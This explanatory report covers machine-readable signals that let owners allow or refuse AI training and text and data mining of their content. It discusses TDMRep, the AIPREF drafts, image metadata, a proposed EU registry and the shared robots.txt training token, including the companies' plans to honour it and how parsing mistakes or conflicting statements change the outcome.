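The asterisk stands for any characters. The order of the rules in this file matters because the W3C group requires programs to use "the most specific match", which it defines as the first match in sequence. If the magazine swapped the two rules, the general one would match every address, and a program that followed the definition would never reach the exception. A programmer used to robots.txt might choose the longest match instead and allow mining of the free pictures, so two programs could interpret the same file differently.

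The server can also send tdm-reservation as an HTTP header, which overrides the file. A tag in a web page, or metadata in an EPUB ebook or a PDF, overrides both. If any of these has no value, the value it would have overridden still applies. A publisher can therefore put a refusal in an ebook's metadata that overrides a bookshop's site-wide permission, provided that the program reads the metadata.

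What the statement covers depends on the format. W3C describes the HTML tag as covering only the text of a page, not the pictures, audio or video that the page refers to. If the magazine tags the page that carries the tides essay, the harbour photograph next to it remains open to mining unless another signal covers it. The tag also cannot set different terms for different passages. An EPUB file's metadata, by contrast, covers everything in the package, so a publisher cannot set separate terms for a photograph licensed from an agency.

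For PDFs, the report refers to "every page in the document". Wyatt (2026), in *Using TDMRep to license AI mining of PDFs*, considers this too vague because a PDF can contain other files and its individual pictures can have their own metadata. Wyatt's organisation, the PDF Association, reads a document-level statement as covering all pages and resources in the file. It recommends that each embedded file also contain a matching statement, so that the refusal stays with the file if somebody extracts it. It also advises against encrypting the metadata, because a program could not then read the refusal.

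Merging files is harder. If an editor combines several papers into one PDF, statements from the originals can end up attached to parts of the new file, and the W3C report has no rule for whether they override the statement for the whole file. The PDF Association's solution is for software to delete every statement except the one at document level. This leaves programs with only one statement to follow, but if an editor merges a paper with a refusal into an unreserved volume, the refusal is lost. An editor who knows about the problem can reserve the entire volume, but that also refuses mining on behalf of authors who wanted their papers mined.

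Some of these places may eventually disappear from TDMRep. The W3C group noted in April 2025 that a better robots.txt could serve the same purpose as tdmrep.json. It considered replacing that file, and perhaps the headers, with a reference to the IETF's work, but decided to wait for the outcome of that work. The IETF's work would not replace the metadata inside documents, since Illyes and Thomson define no way to embed a preference. They expect embedding to be effective because the statement stays with the asset, but each format would need its own method, and plain text has no standard place for metadata.

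### Statements inside pictures and videos

Photographers have had an embedded signal for longer. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news media, argues that people who make pictures often have no access to the server and want their terms to stay with a picture when somebody downloads and reuses it. With the PLUS Coalition, which works on image licensing standards, IPTC created a field called Data Mining. The field's values include "Allowed", "Prohibited for AI/ML training" and the narrower "Prohibited for Generative AI/ML training". A photographer or filmmaker can write one of them into a file with a single command in ExifTool, a metadata program.

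A second signal uses Content Credentials, signed records of a file's origin and editing history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the specification. C2PA (2026) clarified in January that the specification contains no training opt-out and that the subject is out of scope, though readers often credit it with one, as did an EU consultation. The specification used to contain such statements, but Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* records that statements from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) have replaced them. In CAWG's *Training and Data Mining Assertion*, a creator can give separate answers for data mining, AI inference and AI training, among other uses. Each answer is "allowed", "notAllowed" or "constrained", and a free-text note can explain the constraint. This assertion is closer to AIPREF's vocabulary than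 the IPTC field is, because it has an entry for what models do after training.

An embedded statement survives only if everyone who handles the file leaves the metadata in place. IPTC has crawled news sites monthly since June 2026 to find out how much metadata survives. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that the 1 November crawl covered 7,350 pictures from 477 publishers. Only 9.9% of the pictures contained any IPTC metadata, and 0.54% had Content Credentials. At 377 of the publishers, the crawler found no IPTC metadata in any picture.

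IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) reports that the share of pictures with no embedded metadata of any kind has also risen, from 80% in a 2018 study by the company IMATAG to 89.3% in IPTC's September figures. The two studies sampled differently. IPTC takes only the lead photograph of each article, which is the one most likely to come from an agency with its metadata intact, whereas IMATAG's later survey collected every larger picture on a page. If the 2018 study sampled as broadly, the true decline in embedded metadata is probably steeper.

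These numbers don't show who removed the metadata, or whether anyone added it in the first place, which IPTC concedes is hard to tell from a single download. It blames publishers in some cases and, in others, the delivery networks that resize pictures automatically. In an older IPTC test, some social media sites kept the metadata when a picture stayed the same size but dropped it when they resized the picture. The news site in the example shows a smaller version of the harbour photograph, so it could delete the photographer's refusal without anyone deciding to.

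Publishers can fix this. None of USA Today's pictures had credits in 2019, but 95% of those IPTC sampled in 2026 did. Few publishers would have a training preference to preserve, though. IPTC found the Data Mining field in 47 pictures, from 14 of 547 publishers. The CAWG statement appeared at one of 502 publishers, which was IPTC itself, according to its *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion*.

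IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* lists both of these among three signals that stay with a picture when somebody copies it. The third, a "noai" directive that the art site DeviantArt introduced in 2022, does not belong in that group, because it sits in an HTTP header or in the surrounding web page and is lost when a reader saves the picture to disk.

### Fingerprints and the EU registry plan

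A registry avoids the problem of stripped metadata by storing the statement separately from the file. Illyes and Thomson describe a registry as a database that stores preferences with identifiers for the content and a way to identify who declared them. They leave its design to others.

A program has to be able to get the identifier from the file alone, so an ISBN doesn't help with a page of unlabelled text. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes the solution that a feasibility study for the European Commission favours, the International Standard Content Code (ISCC). A program calculates this code from the file, as a kind of fingerprint. One of the code's several layers depends on the exact bytes and changes if anybody saves an image in a new format. Another reflects the content and can still identify the work after compression, cropping or small edits.

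A rightsholder would calculate the code for the harbour photograph and register a refusal under it. An AI company that found a copy anywhere on the web would calculate the code for that copy and look it up. The company would need the file before it could calculate the code, so this check cannot replace a rule about fetching. The study therefore describes a second check that would let companies exclude whole websites before crawling them.

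A fingerprint survives modest changes to a file, but changing the content enough produces a different code. The Wolters Kluwer post, which argues strongly for fingerprints, therefore goes too far in saying that copying or reformatting a file cannot remove or alter one. The registry also has to decide how similar two codes must be to count as a match. A threshold that is too lenient might match another photographer's picture of the same harbour and apply a refusal that its owner never made, while one that is too strict would miss heavily cropped copies.

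| Signal | Copy on another site | Resized or converted file | Short quotation | Later change of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in robots.txt or tdmrep.json | Lost | Kept if the new file's address matches the rule | Lost | Counts from the next fetch |
| HTTP header | Lost unless the new server sends it too | Kept if the server sends it with the new file | Lost | Counts from the next fetch |
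| Metadata in the file | Kept if nobody strips it | Often lost | Lost | Does not reach existing copies |
| Registry entry with fingerprint | Kept | Usually kept | Probably lost | Counts from the next lookup |

No method handles quotations well. The student's thesis is a new file with its own address and fingerprint, and the two paragraphs it quotes from the tides essay are a small part of it. A registry could store codes for individual paragraphs, but then it would also flag every review that lawfully quotes the essay. For short quotations, losing the essay's stated preference is probably acceptable, and perhaps right, since the student has a claim to decide how the thesis is used.

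A refusal that covers every copy of a work can also conflict with permission granted for one of them. Suppose the magazine refuses training on its own site but sells the essay to an educational site whose readers and partners may train on it. If statements are tied to locations, each site can state its own terms for its own copy. A refusal tied to the work would cover the educational site's copy too, so the registry would need an exception for it. A program that found the essay in a dataset, with no record of its source, could not tell whether the exception applied.

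Location schemes have their own problem when datasets are stripped of duplicates, as they usually are when a company collects billions of pages. The company may have copies of the essay from both the magazine, with a refusal, and the fan's blog, without one. Keller and Thomson define an asset as a digital file or stream. If the two files are two assets, the company can discard the magazine's copy and train on the blog's. If they are one asset with two statements, the refusal takes precedence under the draft's combining rule. The first reading fits the definition better, but under it the magazine's refusal would have little effect on anything popular enough for people to repost.

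An EU registry remains a proposal. Preiss (2026) reported on 14 July, in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*, that the Commission's study found the idea technically feasible and recommended a pilot, with a central search tool that links industry or national bodies. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, the registry would not store works, sell licences or "adjudicate ownership". Rightsholders could keep using robots.txt, TDMRep and embedded metadata alongside it.

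The Commission has since consulted more widely on copyright and AI, from 29 September to 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). In its notes for the consultation, *Key Issues* (2026), the nonprofit Creative Commons proposes both a common standard and an EU registry. STM, an association of scientific publishers, objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that a registry would be expensive to build and maintain and would not resolve whether AI companies comply. In *Copyright & AI*, written for a technology industry group's blog, Wham (2026) warns the Commission against mandating flawed opt-outs and wants it to support international standards. The British government had also considered a "do not train" registry, and Pinsent Masons reports that the government has shelved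 its proposal for an opt-out system and is gathering more evidence.

STM's objection is correct but applies to every scheme in this field. The concern about matching, which is especially important for text, is the stronger reason for doubt. A pilot could test it at a fraction of the cost of a full registry.

### Changed preferences and finished models

Suppose a crawler fetched the tides essay on 1 March, when the magazine had stated no preference, and the magazine added "train-ai=n" to robots.txt on 1 April. Illyes and Thomson's draft takes the preference from the copy of robots.txt that is current when the crawler fetches the page, and later changes "do not retroactively apply". The refusal applies only after the crawler has fetched the new robots.txt and then fetched the essay again. A company that has not returned to the site can train a model on the March copy in May without conflicting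 with the draft.

One practical argument for this rule is that a company can store the preference next to each file when it fetches the file, and doesn't have to check billions of addresses again before every training run. The rule disadvantages owners who find out late that somebody has been collecting their pages. If the magazine adds the refusal and bars the crawler from the site in the same edit, a compliant crawler will not fetch the essay again, so the refusal will not apply to the March copy. The owner would have to let the crawler back in once for the refusal to register, which an angry owner is unlikely to do.

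The status of the March copy is also unclear once the crawler has returned. The company now has two files from the same address, one with a refusal and one without. Illyes and Thomson write that a change applies to a resource once the crawler has retrieved it again, which suggests that the refusal now covers the essay as a whole. But if the refusal had arrived as a header, it would cover only the content of that one response, and the company could argue that it does not cover the March copy.

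A registry would let a refusal take effect after a file has been crawled. If a company looks up its files in the registry just before training in May, a refusal from April counts even though the crawler never went back. Wolters Kluwer treats this as one of the main advantages over embedded metadata, which nobody can update in copies that have already spread. Companies would have to repeat the lookup for each training run, and some files in a dataset that were usable one month might not be usable the next.

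None of this affects a model that a company has already trained. The law firm Sidley (2026) notes that such a model generally keeps working after a licence expires, whereas grounding needs continued access to the data. A late refusal therefore has much more effect on AI Use than on AI Training. If a chatbot company fetches the essay again each time a user asks about tides, a new "ai-use=n" takes effect within about a day, which is how long a crawler may rely on a saved robots.txt. If the company trained on the essay last year, a refusal now affects only future models.

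Models also change hands, so what a company may do with a page can depend on what someone later does with the model. Permission for Search, for example, covers training only if the resulting model is used solely for search. Suppose a search company trains a ranking model on the magazine's essays under "train-ai=n, search=y" and then publishes the weights. A second company downloads them and builds a chatbot. It has never fetched an essay or read the magazine's robots.txt, so it has no way of knowing about the condition.

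Keller and Thomson include a short provision for this in version 08, though the working group may still drop it. When a company distributes a model, complying with preferences about training would include "conveying the preferences associated with those assets along with that model". The company could either describe the full range of preferences attached to the training material or indicate which uses of the model are consistent with them. The second option is more practical, because a list of several billion statements would be of little use to someone downloading a model, while a note that the model is for search only would give the chatbot company the information it needs.

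That note would have to follow the strictest preference in the training material, or the company would have to leave out the pages that caused the restriction. On a literal reading, one essay with a refusal among millions of unrestricted pages would keep the whole model out of chatbots. Keller and Thomson do not specify a format for the note or address what happens when the second company trains a new model on the output of the first company's model. They also discuss only distributing a model. A company that keeps its weights and sells access over the internet arguably distributes nothing, although its customers could also put a ranking model to new uses.

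C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* once described a related approach, in which a company could attach a data-mining statement to a model to stop others from using the model and its output to train their own models. That statement expressed the company's own wishes. Under the AIPREF provision, the company would have to pass on the wishes of the people whose work it trained on, which it would have less reason to do carefully.

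## The shared training token of October 2026

By October 2026 the AIPREF group had been arguing about its vocabulary for almost two years. On the 30th of that month Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a short draft that takes one entry from the vocabulary, AI training, and lets owners use it without waiting for the rest. The draft's example is a robots.txt group of three lines:

```
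User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The name in the first line belongs to no crawler. It is a policy token, as Google-Extended is, except that several companies have agreed to read this one. The Disallow and Allow lines below it concern training instead of fetching. As in any robots.txt group, the rule with the longest matching path applies:

| Page | Matching rules | Owner's preference about training |
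|---|---|---|
| /essays/tides.html | Disallow: / | Against |
| /press-kit/harbour.jpg | Both; the Allow path is longer | In favour |
| /press-kit.html | Disallow: / | Against |

The third page falls outside the exception because "/press-kit/" ends in a slash. By adding the Allow line, the owner also expresses a preference "in favor" of training on the press kit, according to the draft's explanation of the example, which Rijo quotes. An owner who refuses training for the whole site therefore cannot stay neutral about one folder.

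GPTBot and other crawlers ignore the group when they decide what to fetch. Sasson points out that a training crawler that respects the refusal will still request the page. The company running the crawler then has to record the owner's preference and leave the page out when it assembles its training data.

### Why old rules do not count

Kelley writes that the draft "introduces no new directive names and no new grammar". The token \_\_usage_ai-training is a valid crawler name because it contains only letters, hyphens and underscores, which RFC 9309 allows. A program that can already check whether GPTBot may fetch a page can use the same code to check whether an imaginary crawler with this name may fetch it. If it may not, the owner objects to training on that page.

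There is one exception that a programmer could easily miss. A crawler without a group of its own falls back on the asterisk group, but as Sasson explains, a wildcard group can never match the token. Otherwise a line such as "Disallow: /archive/", written in 2005 to save bandwidth, would become a refusal of training, and an equally old "Allow: /" would become an invitation to train. A company that simply ran its existing parser with the new name would make this mistake, so it has to check first that the file contains a group for the token.

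If the file has no such group, its owner has not used the token to state a preference about training. Kelley notes that this was true of every robots.txt file when he submitted the draft. Even a site that had blocked GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Google-Extended by name for years had not yet used the shared token.

### Old lines or a new one

The AIPREF group already had a way to refuse training in robots.txt, the Content-Usage line that *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) defines. An earlier proposal, *Robots Exclusion Protocol Extension* (Canel and Madhavan, April 2025), would also have added new lines, such as "DisallowAITraining: /", by attaching a term from the vocabulary to the words Allow and Disallow. Eighteen months later, Madhavan, a product manager for Microsoft's search engine Bing, announced Microsoft's support for Kelley's token.

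Sasson notes that Google's robots.txt parser drops lines it does not recognise, so a company has to change its parser before it can read new ones. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, thinks the main value of Kelley's approach is that many existing crawlers could read the token's group sooner. This advantage is probably smaller than it sounds, because each company still has to pass the preference from the crawler to the people who train its models, which is harder than parsing the group. None of the four companies was honouring the token on the day of the announcements, and Google does not plan to until 2027.

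Kelley's five goals include letting owners set preferences for individual paths and staying as close as possible to the meaning of RFC 9309. Another is to spare owners from restating rules they have already written, because robots.txt files are limited in size. The token avoids this repetition better than Content-Usage does. A magazine whose robots.txt file has thirty named groups has to repeat a Content-Usage line in all thirty, but it writes the token's group only once. The refusal then applies at every participating company, whatever the other groups contain. However, the magazine cannot use the token to refuse training at one company and allow it at another, so it needs the companies' own controls for that.

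Content-Usage is more compact when an owner has preferences about several uses, because a single line can cover training, AI Use and search. Kelley's design has a separate token for each purpose, and he has defined only the one for training. If someone added tokens for the other two, the magazine would have to write three groups and repeat the press-kit exception in each. Content-Usage also works as an HTTP header, which helps when different people control the page and the robots.txt file.

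Reusing the word Disallow also invites confusion between use and access, which appeared in press coverage within a day. Moon (2026), in *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*, describes the signal as one that "blocks scraping for AI training". TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* has a line under its headline suggesting that the token could soon stop scraping, although the article's summary correctly explains that it governs use and not access. This mistake would be unlikely with "train-ai=n", but it is understandable with Disallow, which has been about access since 1994. A site owner who adds the group to reduce crawler traffic will find just as many requests in the server's logs, and may wrongly conclude that the companies are ignoring it.

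### Four companies, several readings

| Company | When it will honour the token | What a refusal will stop |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Training Gemini models, and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI |
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Training; grounding has its own setting |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training; existing crawler controls stay |
| Anthropic | No date; work has begun | Training |

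Google interprets the token most broadly. If a site refuses training through the token and does not mention Google-Extended, Google plans to act as though the site had disallowed Google-Extended, according to the announcement by its search advocate John Mueller (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*). Google-Extended covers grounding as well as training, so the magazine's refusal of training will also remove its essays from the answers that Gemini Apps bases on web pages. The essays will stay in Google Search. They may also still appear in the answers generated there by AI Overviews and AI Mode, because Google-Extended does not block those features (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Google-Extended*).

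Sasson advises owners who value their place in Gemini's answers to allow Google-Extended explicitly. The file would then look like this:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Allow: /
```

This setting keeps the site available for grounding but also permits Google to train Gemini on it. A magazine therefore cannot get every company to stop training on its essays and still have Gemini cite them.

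An old Google-Extended group could accidentally undo a refusal. Suppose the magazine added one in 2024 to protect a single folder, /drafts/. Mueller's rule applies only if the file does not specify Google-Extended. Read literally, that means Google would follow the old group and ignore the token, leaving the rest of the site open to training.

Microsoft treats training and grounding as separate uses. According to Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, a publisher can refuse training and still let Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite its articles. Microsoft will read the training preference from the shared token, or from a tag or header on a single page, which overrides robots.txt for that page. Owners set the grounding preference page by page, and Microsoft treats grounding as allowed unless they refuse it. A middle setting allows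 grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in Web IQ, a service that Microsoft sells to other businesses. That setting may soon matter more to owners, since Dobler (2026), in *Microsoft gibt die Agenten-Suche Web IQ für Azure-Kunden frei*, reported on 19 November that Microsoft had opened Web IQ to all customers of its Azure cloud platform.

The new settings replace two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining noarchive* that site owners use NoArchive to ask search engines not to show the public a stored copy of a page, and that Bing later began treating the tag as a refusal of Copilot answers and AI training too. Owners who had added it years earlier to hide outdated copies had therefore also opted out of these AI uses, perhaps without ever knowing it. Microsoft cannot distinguish them from owners who meant to refuse. Kelley's token avoids this problem because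 nobody had a reason to use it before it had its present meaning.

Microsoft's changeover has four dates:

- On 15 December 2026, sites that still use the old tags can start to record a temporary grounding preference in Bing Webmaster Tools, Microsoft's service for site owners.
- On 1 February 2027, Microsoft begins to honour the new preferences as it crawls.
- On 1 March, NoArchive and NoCache stop counting as AI opt-outs.
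- On 30 September, the temporary preferences expire.

The February date may surprise some site owners. According to Sasson, once Microsoft detects either new preference on a site, it ignores the old tags on all of that site's pages. The shared token is one way to state the new training preference, so it seems to count. If it does, a magazine that adds the token mainly with OpenAI in mind, and leaves NoArchive on its essays, will make those essays available to Copilot from February instead of March. Sasson recommends writing the token's group now, but also converting every old tag before setting any new preference. A site with old tags should therefore convert them before adding the token.

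OpenAI's promise is less detailed. Its announcement describes the signal as being about "foundational generative AI training". This may only be loose wording, but the AIPREF group abandoned a category limited to foundation models in April 2026, and its current definition of AI Training also covers fine-tuning a small generative model. OpenAI will continue to respect its existing crawler controls. Sasson found no explanation of what happens if those controls conflict with the token, for example when a site refuses training through the token but allows GPTBot. The owner might want to let GPTBot fetch pages for some other purpose, but OpenAI runs GPTBot to collect training data, so the permission looks like consent to training. Until OpenAI settles the question, site owners would do well to keep their token and crawler controls consistent.

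Reports differ on whether Anthropic had announced any plans. Sasson wrote on 1 November that the company had announced nothing, while Cooper lists it among the four that had announced plans. They differ in how much weight they give to a message that Kelley sent to the AIPREF mailing list on the afternoon of 30 October. Rijo quotes him as writing that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft". Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, likewise describes Anthropic as having started to build support. Kelley gave no date and did not write that Anthropic's crawlers already followed the token. According to Sasson, Kelley added that support across Anthropic's services would take time.

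### Less work, for one use

The companies mainly argue that the token saves owners from having to keep separate rules for each provider. A site can refuse training at all four companies in one group, and the owner does not have to edit the file if a fifth company joins. Mueller adds that owners benefit from the IETF's definition of training while discussion of the rest of the vocabulary continues. Both arguments are sound, but owners won't save any work until the companies support the token. Until then, owners who want to refuse training need their existing rules as well as the new group.

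Publishers will still depend on AI companies to honour the signal, and the companies have pledged to do so on different timelines, according to *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The pledges cover only the companies that made them. Suppliers of web data may collect the same pages without having promised anything, and Kessler suggests questions that businesses can ask the suppliers they buy from.

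Cooper first criticizes the draft's formal status. It is one of more than a thousand individual drafts submitted to the IETF each year, and the AIPREF group has not adopted it. The group could adopt it, add the idea to its own attachment draft, or do neither. Cooper thinks the draft's status may not matter much in practice. If the largest search and AI companies support the token and owners add it to their files, it could become the usual way to refuse training, whatever the outcome of the formal process.

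That would leave each company to decide what the token means on its services. Working groups exist to settle questions like the disagreement between Google and Microsoft over grounding, and this one will be harder to settle after owners have put the token in their files. Cooper notes that the group is also still discussing some of the wording in the definition of training, so a refusal published now may later cover more or less than it did.

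Cooper expects a long discussion before the draft advances. The IETF (2026) scheduled the plenary of its November meeting for the 19th, less than three weeks after Kelley submitted the draft. That leaves little time for the AIPREF working group, which spent months defining search. Participants from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have been active in AIPREF from the start. Cooper says OpenAI has contributed very little, although OpenAI says its support for the token strengthens its role in the discussions.

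Cooper's second criticism is that there is no search token. Google and Microsoft together have almost the entire web search market, and Cooper argues that they could have made it simple to declare "search: yes; AI training: no". Owners can already partly do this by writing the token's group and leaving the search crawlers alone, and neither company will rank them lower for it. But they cannot state a preference *for* search this way. Under the AIPREF vocabulary, such a preference lets a search company train its ranking models on pages whose owner otherwise refuses training. An owner who relies on the token alone does not say whether this is allowed.

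Cooper also observes that the industry's attention has moved from training to inference, meaning what finished models do with content, while the AIPREF group is still arguing over how to define it. The companies' plans support this. Microsoft built a separate grounding preference alongside the token, and Google interprets a signal nominally about training as also covering grounding. A publisher worried mainly about losing readers to generated answers still has to study each company's controls separately, which the shared token was supposed to make unnecessary.

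## Silence, errors and conflicting statements

If a robots.txt file has no group for Kelley's token, the owner has stated no preference about training. The AIPREF vocabulary has a value for this, "unknown", which may also result when an owner mistypes a firm preference. The company still has to decide whether to train on the page. It also has to decide what to do when one statement about a page allows a use that another disallows.

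### Three values and no default

An owner can write only "y" or "n" for a category of use. Under Keller and Thomson's procedure, a recipient records "unknown" if it finds neither. IETF's *aiprefs* (2025), a set of slides about the model, has no code for "unknown", so an owner who no longer objects to training but does not want to invite it has to delete the old "n".

A company could treat "unknown" as one of the other two values. Keller and Thomson mention this option but take "no position on what default might be assigned". They don't explain why, but they want the vocabulary to work both in countries where a stated preference creates legal obligations and in countries where it doesn't, and any default in the format would probably contradict the law somewhere. Vaughan, in a rival draft of January 2025, also left it to policy whether silence counts as opting in or opting out.

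According to *WG Last Call* (Nottingham, 2025), Rescorla asked how "unknown" differs from "allowed", since a company must eventually either use a file or leave it alone. He also found it odd to discuss defaults in a document that does not require anyone to respect preferences.

The two values differ for some recipients but not others. A company that trains on everything owners have not refused treats them alike, so for that company Rescorla is right that one is unnecessary. But a company that trains only with permission uses the files marked "allowed" and skips the unknown ones. With three values, both companies can read the same statement and tell which owners agreed. According to the IETF minutes for March 2026, Thomson thought Rescorla's change was reasonable but not substantive and preferred to defer it. On 5 November a participant was still trying to clarify the readings in an IETF mailing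 list thread entitled "No preference, default 'allowed', preference in favor".

Earlier drafts nested the categories, which gave owners a partial default. Keller and Thomson kept that rule as late as April 2026. Version 08 has no such default.

### Two ways to read silence

Robots.txt has always treated silence as permission to fetch, and Microsoft's grounding and Google's Gemini training follow the same default. EU copyright law similarly allows anyone with lawful access to a work to use it for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved that use.

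The best argument for this reading is that most owners will never state a preference. Treating silence as refusal would close every abandoned blog to AI systems, with no owner left to grant permission. It would also rule out uses that nobody has thought of yet. Thomson points out in *aipref update* that AI was once such a use, and that the first large models would have been harder to build if owners had been able to refuse unforeseen uses in advance. He is discussing explicit refusals, but a default of refusal would apply much more widely because it would also cover owners who had never considered the matter.

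Thomson also describes the opposing view, that people who think AI companies take work without paying might welcome such an obstacle because a company that needs permission has to negotiate. Nate Hake, a working group participant, seems to treat consent as the starting point too. In October 2026 he asked on the mailing list, "Why are we protecting non-consensual AI 'user' usage?"

Silence is also weak evidence that an owner agrees. A recipient cannot distinguish the photographer whose refusal was lost when a news site resized her picture from one who never objected. Keller and Thomson acknowledge that a recipient "will remain ignorant" of any preference sent by a method it has not implemented. Publishing software cannot solve this by writing "n" for everybody, because recipients may then doubt that any refusal reflects a choice, as advertisers did when a browser switched on Do Not Track by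 default.

Leaving the default unspecified is defensible for a format that has to work in many countries, but it gives the choice to the party that gains from using the content. Most companies will presumably treat silence as permission, so an owner who cares about a use should state a preference about it.

### How a typing mistake erases a refusal

The syntax for statements comes from *Structured Field Values for HTTP* (Nottingham and Kamp), a general standard for HTTP headers. It defines several data types, including the dictionary, which is a comma-separated list of key-value pairs. The bare n in "search=n" is a token, but it would be a string if it were in quotation marks. A key without a value means "true".

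A program parses the whole statement into a dictionary and then looks up the three labels. The tokens y and n count as preferences. Any other value makes only that category unknown, and the program does not report an error. If the statement breaks the syntax rules, parsing fails and every category becomes unknown. The syntax standard, *RFC 9651*, is deliberately strict and does not let programs repair a faulty statement.

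| What the owner writes | Training | Search | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `train-ai=n, search=n` | Disallowed | Disallowed | No mistake |
| `train-ai=n, search="n"` | Disallowed | Unknown | The quotation marks turn the token into a string |
| `train-ai=no, search=n` | Unknown | Disallowed | Only y and n have a meaning |
| `train-ai=n, train-ai, search=n` | Unknown | Disallowed | The repeated key means "true" and replaces the n |
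| `Train-AI=n, search=n` | Unknown | Unknown | A capital letter in a key makes parsing fail |
| `search=y; train-ai=n` | Unknown | Allowed | After a semicolon, the text is a parameter of "search", which programs ignore |
| `train-ai=n, train-ai=y` | Allowed | Unknown | The last value for a key replaces earlier ones |

The capital letter is an easy mistake, because crawler names in robots.txt are not case-sensitive. The semicolon is harder to catch, because the line is still valid and a syntax checker would accept it. A company that reads the line finds permission for search and no objection to training.

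Programs have to agree on which value to keep, even if choosing the last one seems arbitrary. In a 2020 discussion of the rule that included Nottingham, developers recalled security flaws that arose because some programs kept the first value and others the last.

A key can also appear twice in a statement when two systems each add it. Suppose the magazine's server sends the header "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" and the company that delivers its pages adds another, "Content-Usage: train-ai=y". The syntax standard requires a program to join the two lines with a comma before parsing them. The second value then replaces the first, so the magazine appears to have agreed to training.

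### Failing open or closed

The preference is "unknown" both when an owner writes nothing and when an owner writes the faulty statement `train-ai="n"`. A program can still tell the two cases apart because only the second has a line to parse. Keller and Thomson leave the default to the recipient, so a company can treat a faulty statement more cautiously than silence and still conform to the draft.

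If the company fails open, it uses the file as though the owner had not objected. If it fails closed, it leaves the file out. Let p be the probability that the owner meant to refuse, H the harm of using the file against the owner's wishes, and L the loss from leaving out a file that the owner would have allowed. Failing closed is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × L

When a statement about AI training is faulty, the expected harm of using the page is usually greater than that of leaving it out. Somebody who writes a line about AI training probably wants to refuse it, and the company cannot easily remove an essay from a finished model. If the company leaves the essay out, it loses one file among billions. Leaving a page out of search mainly hurts the owner, who could disappear from the results because of a capital letter. Wrongly including a page is also easier to undo in search, since the search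 engine can drop it as soon as the owner corrects the line. A careful company would therefore keep a page with a faulty statement in its search index but leave it out of its training data.

If programs guessed what the owner meant, one company might read `"n"` as a refusal and another might not, so owners could not predict the result. Strict parsing is meant to prevent this. It normally also exposes mistakes, because when a header fails, something on the website stops working and an engineer fixes it. But when a refusal fails, the owner sees no change in the pages or the crawlers. If publishing software checked each statement and showed the owner in plain words what it meant, it would catch most of these mistakes, including the semicolon.

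### When two statements disagree

Keller and Thomson resolve conflicts one category at a time. If any statement disallows the use, the result is "disallowed". Otherwise, if any statement allows it, the result is "allowed". If none mentions it, the result is "unknown". The rule amounts to taking the maximum on a scale where unknown is 0, allowed is 1 and disallowed is 2:

| | Unknown (0) | Allowed (1) | Disallowed (2) |
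|---|---|---|---|
| **Unknown (0)** | Unknown | Allowed | Disallowed |
| **Allowed (1)** | Allowed | Allowed | Disallowed |
| **Disallowed (2)** | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |

The largest number in a list does not depend on the order of the numbers or on how often each one appears. A company can therefore merge statements as its crawlers find them, and reading the same robots.txt file twice does not change the result. Another statement can raise the maximum but never lower it, so an added permission changes the result only if it was "unknown", and one refusal overrides any number of permissions.

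Merging statements makes it harder to withdraw a refusal. If a company has stored only the merged result, "disallowed", and the photographer later drops her objection, the company can't tell whether the magazine had objected too. It has to keep the separate statements and take the maximum again whenever one changes.

Merging can also produce a result that neither party wanted. Suppose the magazine allows search but not AI training for the harbour photograph ("train-ai=n, search=y"), while the photographer allows training but not search ("train-ai=y, search=n"). The combined result refuses both uses. A stranger's statement in place of the photographer's would have the same effect, since statements often arrive without proof of who made them.

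### An exception for one file

In February 2026 Yudong Sheng, a new participant from Nanchang University, asked the group what a crawler should do if robots.txt disallows training but a page's header allows it. Thomson replied that the crawler should follow the robots.txt preference. John Mueller of Google objected that the header should take precedence because it applies to a single page, whereas a robots.txt line for "/foo" also covers "/foo/bar" and "/foobarbuzz". Martin (2026), who founded a company that licenses web content to AI developers, agreed with Mueller in *Priority conflict between HTTP Header and Robots.txt in draft-ietf-aipref-attach*, and compared the problem to CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. Broad CSS rules set defaults, and narrower rules override them.

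Thomson answered the next day that the vocabulary treats all sources as equal by default, but that a method of attachment may set its own precedence. He was not sure owners would need this often enough to justify the added complexity. According to the IETF minutes for June 2025, the question had been assigned to the attachment draft, but the August 2026 version by Illyes and Thomson does not rank headers above or below robots.txt.

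An owner who wants to make an exception therefore has to know where to write it. In each row below, the magazine has written both "n" and "y" about training, and both apply to the same essay:

| Where the two preferences are | Result |
|---|---|
| "n" for the whole site and "y" for the essay's folder, both in robots.txt | Allowed |
| "n" and "y" for the same path, on two Content-Usage lines in robots.txt | Disallowed |
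| "n" in robots.txt, "y" in the header | Disallowed |
| "y" in robots.txt, "n" in the header | Disallowed |
| "n" and then "y" in a single statement, or in two header lines | Allowed |

A longer path in robots.txt can exempt a page from a site-wide refusal because the crawler selects one line from the file before it combines statements from different sources. A header is a separate statement that the crawler combines with the selected line, so it can add a refusal but can't override one. If robots.txt refuses training across the whole site, an editor who can change headers but not robots.txt can't release a single press photograph for training.

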